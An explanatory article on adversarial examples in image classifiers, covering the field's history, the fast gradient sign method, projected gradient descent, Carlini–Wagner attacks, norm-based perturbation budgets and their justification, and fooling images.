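# Defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers, and limits on how far pixels may move

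## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer, although people would still give it the same label. Image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "frog" or "truck", are the most studied case. Barely noticeable changes to the pixels can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defences, including training classifiers on altered images, cleaning images before classifying them, and building classifiers that provably withstand small changes. Many of these defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them.

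Attacks and defences both assume a limit on how much pixel values may change. Without one, an attacker could replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The perturbation is the difference in pixel values between the altered image and the original. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation an experiment allows.

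### Images, scores and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and one step of brightness is 1/255, or about 0.004. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32×32 pixels, or 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Its classifiers usually choose among 1,000 classes and take images of 224×224 pixels, or 224×224×3 = 150,528 numbers. Much of the early work used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in shades of grey with 28×28 = 784 numbers each.

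A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns the pixel list into one score per class. The softmax formula converts the scores z into confidences that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for frog, cat and truck give confidences of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The confidences reflect only how the scores compare with one another, and they add up to 100% even for a picture with no recognisable object.

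Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. In the example it is 0.17 if the picture shows a frog and 2.17 if it shows a cat. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, and the training algorithm shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute a slope for each pixel value, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Most attacks start from these slopes, called the input gradient, which number 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and take one forward pass and one backward pass through the network to compute.

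### The discovery

Spammers were evading classifiers in the 2000s, before researchers turned their attention to images. They got past linear filters, which add up a weight for each word in a message. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, many researchers at the time hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented in 2013 and put online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed that the hope was misplaced. They treated evasion as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts from an input that the classifier gets right and follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill. If a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the start, the attacker moves the input back to the edge of the permitted region.

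Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, trained on 100 digits to tell a 3 from a 7. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels across the 784 pixels. Following the gradient alone produced an image that the classifier labelled a 7 but that only weakly resembled one. After they added a term to the objective that pulled the image toward known 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

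Biggio and colleagues' practical target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any without breaking the file. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. The attack was almost as effective when the attacker had to work on a substitute classifier trained on only 100 files. Neural networks appeared more resistant, which Biggio and colleagues attributed to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero, so the search stops almost at once. The extra term that pulls toward legitimate files got the search moving again, and many more files evaded detection. Later researchers found the same problem in defended image classifiers and named it gradient masking.

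Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the classifier assign x + r to l while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, and adjusted the weight c until the classifier assigned x + r to l.

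Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. On AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, they altered randomly chosen photographs until the network classified each one as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two brightness steps out of 255. Random noise has no comparable effect. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations of about 0.06 computed for a particular classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%.

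The same altered images also misled other networks, which was more surprising. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Test digits altered to defeat the first network produced 5.9% errors on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1, the errors rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Quirks of a single training run cannot explain this. They guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, spread through the space of images as rational numbers are spread among the reals, so that a random point almost never lands in a pocket even though every point is close to one.

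### Kinds of attack and two kinds of accuracy

Making AlexNet classify an image as "ostrich" is a targeted attack. The attacker picks the target class and lowers the loss for that class. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so the attacker only has to raise the loss for the source class, which is the original image's class. The difference matters on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed to a similar one.

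Attackers also differ in what they know. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has the network's architecture, weights and gradients, and black-box if they can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Withholding the weights gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it and submit them to the original, as Biggio and colleagues did with their PDF files.

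Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for comparing defences, defines ideal robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation of 3,072 values, so in practice robust accuracy means the share of images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on the ideal figure, because a better attack may find more errors.

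A model can have high clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained a standard model, one that learns only from ordinary images, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.9%, but its robust accuracy was 0.0% with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value.

### The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

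The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient of the loss L for an image x with correct label y, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Using only the signs of the slopes suits a limit that lets each value change by up to ε. The attack changes every value by the full ε, however small its slope.

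The paper's best-known picture is a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, misclassified as a gibbon. The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness step in an ordinary image file after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a plain linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images.

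Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that centres on how linear classifiers fail. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If each entry of η is ε times the sign of the matching weight, the small contributions add up to a shift of ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. As images get larger, this shift grows with n even though ε, the limit on how far each pixel value may move, stays the same.

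Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights that all have size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255, about 0.031:

- With every change aligned with its weight, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96.
- With random signs the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.017.

Suppose this score decides between two classes, a positive score means "frog", and the image starts at 0.5, which is a confidence of 62%. Random changes leave the confidence at about 62%. Aligned changes lower the score to −0.46 and the confidence in "frog" to 39%, though no value moves further than before. Random signs would produce the same shift only if each value moved by about 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white. This is why a classifier can classify an image correctly despite heavy noise but fail on a perturbation too small for people to see.

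Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly. Designers favour components such as the rectified linear unit, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. This could also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so moving an image in similar directions causes them to misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an example, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. As the researchers increased ε along the gradient-sign direction, wrong answers persisted over long unbroken stretches rather than appearing in fine pockets.

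### What the linear account leaves unexplained

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the shift stays the same in proportion to the score. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to defeat them looked equally strong. This objection refutes the claim that many dimensions are enough to make a classifier fragile, but it doesn't affect the gap between aligned and random changes, which grows as √n regardless of the score.

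Tanay and Griffin built a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image in one class was half noise and half black, and each image in the other was half noise and half white. Following the gradient turned the black half grey and then white, so the image really had changed class by the time the classifier changed its answer. Linearity alone therefore does not predict which classifiers have adversarial examples, or how the perturbations look. The perturbations that defeat linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the one for GoogLeNet looks like fine noise. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the boundary between classes can tilt until it runs close to the data, in directions along which real images hardly vary.

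Direct measurements count against the idea that deep networks are close to linear around an image. A network of rectified linear units is made of linear pieces, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly which pieces lie on the line from an image to its fast-gradient version. If the network were strictly linear there, the line would cross only one piece. They found many, and more in the attack direction than in a random one. The slopes of the pieces also varied widely, with the gradient along the line differing from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. The fast-gradient method can still work, because a step raises the loss as long as enough of the gradient's signs are right.

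Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by following the curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 4/255, the single-step fast gradient sign method reduced a standard model's accuracy to 38.0%. Projected gradient descent, which took twenty smaller steps and recomputed the gradient at each, reduced it to 0.2%. After further training on adversarial examples, the model's accuracy was 61.0% under the first attack and 56.9% under the second. The gap narrowed because the loss around each image had become much closer to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to too much linearity, but here the more robust network was the more linear one. Penalising curvature directly, with no adversarial examples in training, also gave 36.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training.

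The two findings are compatible because the slope of the loss and its linearity are different properties. If the loss is perfectly linear near an image, the Euclidean distance to a wrong answer is c/‖g‖, where c is the rise in loss needed for an error and ‖g‖ is the length of the input gradient. A linear loss therefore makes an image vulnerable only when its slope is steep. The linear account does not explain why ordinary training produces steep slopes in directions that mean nothing to people. One group of explanations is based on the features that networks learn, some of which predict the label well but are invisible to people.

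Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a related proposal based on the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker who slightly changes many overlapping features can change one important feature a lot, because small aligned changes add up inside the network too. In toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more overlap generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced the overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that as different small models came to arrange their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. It treats overlap as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

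There is less evidence from real image classifiers. No method exists for setting the overlap in a full-size network and measuring the effect on its robustness, so Gorton and Lewis could show only that robust versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, have less overlap by an indirect measure. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, again used toy networks, which reconstruct their input instead of classifying it. When trained on adversarial examples, these networks discarded exactly the 70 features out of 100 that Elimadi had made weak and easy to disturb. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

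## Limits on how far pixels may move

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which perturbations the attacker could use. Researchers usually cap the perturbation's norm, a formula that combines all the pixel changes into one number, at a budget ε.

### Four measures of size

Four norms are in common use, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define most of them. For a perturbation δ with one entry δ_i per pixel value:

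- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δ_i|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δ_i²).
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |δ_i|.
- L0 is the number of values that change at all. On colour images some researchers count whole pixels instead.

A separate rule, the box constraint, keeps every pixel value in the altered image between 0 (black) and 1 (white), because files and screens can't represent values outside that range.

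Take a grey image of only four pixels, with values 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95. Here are three ways to change it:

| Change to the four values | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 4 |
| +0.2, +0.2, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 2 |
| +0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 |

An L1 budget of 0.4 permits all three changes. An L∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the change spread over all four pixels, and an L0 budget of 1 permits only the change to a single pixel. An L2 budget of 0.3 permits every change except the large one to a single pixel. The box constraint limits the attacker further. The last pixel is nearly white, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can darken it by 0.1 but brighten it by only 0.05. Under an L0 budget, only the box constraint limits how far a chosen pixel can move, so the pixel can go all the way to black or white.

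Researchers call the set of perturbations within a budget a norm ball, though only the L2 ball is round. For an image with two values, the L∞ ball is a square, the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner, and the L0 ball with a budget of 1 is a cross. None of these norms closely matches how people see differences between images. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing only the top left pixel by ε has the same L∞ size as changing every pixel by ε, although the results look very different.

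### Converting between budgets

If an attacker changes each of an image's n values by ε, the perturbation has an L2 norm of ε√n and an L1 norm of εn. On CIFAR-10, where n is 3,072, an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74. On ImageNet, where n is 150,528, an L∞ limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 6.09.

On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and the limit of 8 brightness steps per value each allow perturbations that the other excludes. An attacker can use the whole L2 budget on one value, which then moves by about 127 steps. Spread evenly, the same budget moves each value by only 2.3 steps, whereas moving every value by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the budget.

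An L2 ball of radius ε√n covers the whole L∞ ball of radius ε. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses L2 budgets of this size, pairing an L∞ budget of 0.1 with an L2 budget of 2.8 on MNIST, and 4/255 with 0.87 on CIFAR-10. However, the L2 ball also allows much larger changes to individual pixels. With a radius of 1.74, an attacker can turn one pixel from black to white, since changing its three colour values by 1 each gives an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. A radius of 6.09 allows twelve such changes. So no L2 budget is equivalent to a given L∞ budget, and *RobustBench* ranks models separately for each norm.

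### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack within a fixed budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test models and to train them. With an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
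3. If the result lies outside the allowed set, replace it with the nearest image inside. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then, if time permits, begin again from another random start and keep the best result.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection. The allowed set is the overlap of the norm ball and the box, as *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) writes it out.

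Under an L∞ limit, the projection handles each value separately. Suppose a value is 100 in the original image, on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε is 8, so it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at 105, and the gradient points towards a brighter pixel. With steps of 2, the value moves to 107 and then to 109, which the projection brings back to 108. It stays there until the gradient changes sign, and the next step then lowers it to 106. A value that is 250 in the original image may range only from 242 to 255, because the scale ends at 255.

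Other norms require different steps and projections. For L2, the attacker moves along the gradient itself and scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that. For L1, the projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, and changes smaller than that amount become zero.

When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues changed pixels in 7 steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 from the original value. Their hardest test used 20 steps. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3. The steps add up to more than the limit, so a pixel can reach the limit and still move back.

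PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, yet their final losses were almost the same. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. More steps and starts did strengthen the attack somewhat, lowering a robust MNIST model's accuracy from 93.2% against 40 steps from one start to 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. The conjecture also depends on networks having informative gradients, which many later defences masked.

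### A penalty in place of a fixed budget

PGD takes the budget as given and looks for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier report a chosen target class, which is what Szegedy and colleagues had sought in 2013. They put no ceiling on the perturbation and charge for its size:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

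Here f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, or zero once the target is ahead. With scores of 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck, and truck as the target, f is 3. The constant c sets the weight given to reducing f relative to keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective. If it is too large, the f term dominates and distance has almost no effect on the search. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with needlessly large perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore find a good c for each image by binary search.

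Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the average perturbation was up to three times larger with the worst version than with the best. Versions based on the softmax confidence did badly because its slope is tiny near the original image and grows exponentially on the way to the target, so no single c suits the whole path. Raw scores change more evenly. They also avoided clipping pixel values by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over w.

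The penalty form works for L2 but fails for L∞, which measures only the largest change. Suppose one value has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The penalty reduces the first change but ignores the second, which grows until it is the larger of the two. The penalty then reduces the second and ignores the first. Carlini and Wagner replaced the L∞ term with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes were below it.

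Carlini and Wagner's attacks reached the target class on every image they tried. For randomly chosen targets on standard models, the changes had an average L∞ size of 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is about three brightness steps, so a limit of 8/255 is more than twice what an attacker typically needs there. Rounding to whole brightness steps can undo attacks this small, so they rounded their results and, where the attack then failed, adjusted one value at a time until it worked again.

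*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists two well-defined measures of robustness: the worst loss within a budget, and the average or median smallest distance to an adversarial example. The smallest distances carry more information, because robust accuracy at any ε is the share of test images whose distance is greater than ε. However, an attack finds only an upper bound on the distance, and the bound can be loose. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) attacked the robust MNIST model trained by Mądry and colleagues and found a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, the improvement was small.

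### Capping each change in an L1 attack

The three perturbations in the table above have the same L1 size, but one is a faint change across the whole image and another is a single bright dot. Attacks limited by L1 size tend to produce dots. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether these attacks have to produce dots in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

The experiments kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move. The budget was a total change of 4 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 20 on ImageNet. The cap ran from 1, which has no effect because values already lie between 0 and 1, down through 64/255, 32/255 and so on to 2/255. Three attacks were run on six standard models, for 18 combinations. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, SLIDE changes only the values with the steepest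 slopes at each step, and FMN looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Each attack took 100 steps, and success rates covered only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

The projection has to apply the cap and the L1 budget together. Suppose a step proposes changes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 to the four-pixel image, with an L1 budget of 0.4. Without a cap, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each change, stopping at zero, which leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With a cap of 0.2, it subtracts only 0.1, because the cap also reduces the largest change. The result is 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the second pixel gets the budget that the first could not use. Applying the cap after the uncapped projection would give 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 and leave a quarter of the budget unused.

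In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its uncapped success rate, and the median peak change fell by 80%. The effective number of changed values, which Shirian and colleagues computed as the square of the L1 size divided by the square of the L2 size, nearly tripled. This number is 4, 2 and 1 for the three rows of the table. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, capping the change to each value at four brightness steps lowered APGD's success rate from 89.0% to 85.0%.

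Capped attacks might look more spread out only because they use less of the total change allowed. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with the same total change that the capped attack had used. For APGD on ResNet-50, the median peak change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. Trimming perturbations after the search worked much less well than applying the cap during it. On a CIFAR-10 model with a cap of 16/255, FMN succeeded on 3.8% of images after trimming and on 91.9% when it applied the cap throughout the search.

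These numbers measure the success of particular searches, which were imperfect. On an ImageNet transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, although every capped perturbation was also available without the cap. The SLIDE comparison is also harder to interpret, because the projection method changed along with the cap. Results for robust models were mixed. On two models trained against L∞ perturbations, APGD met the 95% standard only without a cap, while SLIDE met it with a cap of 64/255 on one and 4/255 on the other. The results for standard models show fairly clearly that their weakness under an L1 limit doesn't depend on large changes to a few pixels.

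L1 also has no standard budget. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), which combines the same kinds of constraint, allows an average change of 4/255 per value. That totals 48 for an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, twelve times the budget in Shirian and colleagues' experiments.

### Where the customary budgets came from

The usual L∞ limits are 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early argument for such limits based on how cameras store images. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not treat two pictures differently if they differ by less than that at every value. The argument is sound, but it supports a limit of about one brightness step rather than the eight allowed on CIFAR-10.

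Goodfellow and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 for MNIST. They argued that each pixel in a scanned digit represents either ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate values within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity, but many other limits would also meet that aim.

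An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. One paper reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but it tested only with the single-step fast gradient sign method, and a score that high at that budget shows only that the attack was weak.

A budget of 0.3 is much larger than 8/255, but it is easier to defend against on MNIST than on photographs because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a defender rounds every pixel to black or white, the original and altered digits can differ in at most that 6%, or about 47 of 784 pixels. This defence does not carry over to photographs, so success at 0.3 on MNIST is weak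 evidence about other images.

For some years, budgets varied from paper to paper. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half of Mądry and colleagues' value, and 0.005 on a reduced version of ImageNet, little more than one brightness step. In 2020, *RobustBench* adopted thresholds already established in the literature, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, on the grounds that the true label should stay the same for every image within them. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports searching for a rigorous justification of the usual value of about 0.03 and finding none. It objects that *RobustBench*'s reasoning would support other values equally well, and adds that a model that outperforms others at one ε may do worse than them at another, so a ranking at a single budget can mislead.

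The best support for a limit of 8/255 is that CIFAR-10 images altered by that much look much like the originals. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats perturbations of this size as imperceptible and separates them from larger ones, which make people see some images as a different class. This makes 8/255 a reasonable convention but doesn't establish it as the point at which labels begin to change.

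### The true label, the worst case and the attacker

The limit on how far pixels may move has three purposes. It is a proxy for the condition that the correct label has not changed, it makes "the worst the attacker can do" a definite quantity, and it describes what a real attacker is able or willing to do. It can fail at any one of these and still serve the other two.

An adversarial example depends on the image keeping its true label. Researchers can't ask people what every altered image depicts, so they assume that small changes leave the true class the same, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues state in their definition. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) limited the number of pixels that could change, an L0-style limit, and checked it on people. The attack set chosen pixels of MNIST digits to maximum brightness, changing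 up to 14.5% of the image. It reached the target class 97.1% of the time and changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. People still read the digits correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels.

That result holds for the pixels the attack chose. Papernot and colleagues' limit lets an attacker add ink to about 113 pixels of a scanned digit. This defines the worst case precisely, but the attacker can use a few dozen of those pixels to close the left side of a 3 and make a real 8. A classifier that then labels the image an 8 is right, but the test counts it as wrong. Mądry and colleagues noticed a similar problem on MNIST at an L2 budget of 4.5, where the perturbations were large enough to confuse a person.

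A definite worst case is what makes a claim about a defence testable. One misclassified image inside the ball refutes a claim of robustness there, and images outside it do not count. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that promises to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5. An attack with an L∞ size below 0.1 teaches people something useful about that defence but does not break its promise. (On MNIST such a perturbation can have a length of 2.8.) The limit also gives training a target. Mądry and colleagues look for the weights θ that solve

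min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, and PGD approximates it.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises the broadcast, because such attacks happen in practice. The pirate crops the picture, adds a border or films a television screen, and viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The requirement that the match remain watchable accurately describes this attacker's limits and guarantees that the true label doesn't change. But no formula separates watchable videos from unwatchable ones, so nobody can project onto the set of watchable videos or compute the worst case within it.

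By contrast, a budget of 8/255 almost always leaves the image's correct label unchanged and makes the worst case well defined, but the pirate has no reason to stay within it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic situation in which an attacker is given a fixed image and may make only undetectable changes, and they found no convincing one. They concluded that papers which justify small-perturbation defences as security measures mostly study attack scenarios with no real counterpart.

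Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, who also co-wrote that critique, accept that norm limits match real threats poorly. They reply that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, since that attacker can make tiny changes too. *RobustBench* likewise calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. The reply is persuasive when the attacker can set pixel values exactly, for instance by uploading a file. It is weaker for the pirate who films a screen, because the camera will not reproduce a pattern of one-step changes.

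Gilmer and colleagues criticise only work that claims to improve security, and there are other reasons to study the worst case, such as finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search may find one much sooner. For that purpose, the limit on pixel changes must preserve the image's true label and define a feasible search, but it need not describe any attacker.

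## What optimisation produces when pixels may move freely

When pixels may move only slightly, an altered photograph of a frog still looks like a frog. Without that limit, an optimiser can also start from a grey or noisy image and change the pixels in whatever way raises the score of one class, a procedure called activation maximisation. On a classifier trained in the ordinary way, the resulting image usually scores extremely well but shows nothing a person can recognise.

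### Raising one class score

Researchers first used activation maximisation to see what a network had learned. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to an ImageNet classifier. They looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the raw score for class c, ‖I‖ is the Euclidean length of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network took images with the average training image subtracted, so they started from all zeros, which stands for that average. They then moved the pixel values uphill along the gradient in repeated steps. At the end they added the average image back.

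The search set no limit on how far pixels could move, but the penalty pulled every value towards the average. The resulting pictures contained recognisable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several aspects of a class in one image.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score because an optimiser can raise the softmax confidence by lowering the other classes' scores, without adding anything to the image that belongs to the class. With the earlier scores of 4 for frog, 2 for cat and 1 for truck, lowering the cat score to −2 and the truck score to −3 raises the confidence in "frog" from 84% to 99.7%, even though the frog score is unchanged. When they maximised the confidence instead, the images were less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, saw the same difference but suggested another possible cause, that the softmax is harder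 to optimise through.

### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) optimised images to maximise a classifier's confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the resulting images depicted nothing recognisable, even though the classifier assigned them to a class with high confidence. They named these fooling images. Unlike an adversarial example, a fooling image has no original, so it has no source class and no perturbation to measure.

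The main method was evolution, which needs no gradients. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It picks one of these at random, alters it at random, and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores a higher confidence for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image.

Nguyen and colleagues represented images in two ways. In the first, every pixel value mutates independently. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. This second method can produce recognisable pictures, as visitors to the website PicBreeder had already shown by selecting images they liked and breeding new ones from them.

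They tested LeNet, which made 0.94% errors on MNIST, and AlexNet, which made 42.6% errors on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| How the images were represented | Classifier | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Patterns from coordinates | LeNet (MNIST) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Independent pixels | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Patterns from coordinates | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

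The images with independent pixels looked like television static. On ImageNet most of these runs failed, but 45 classes still reached 99% confidence. The patterned images received about as much confidence as real photographs. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on validation photographs it classified correctly and 60.3% on all validation photographs.

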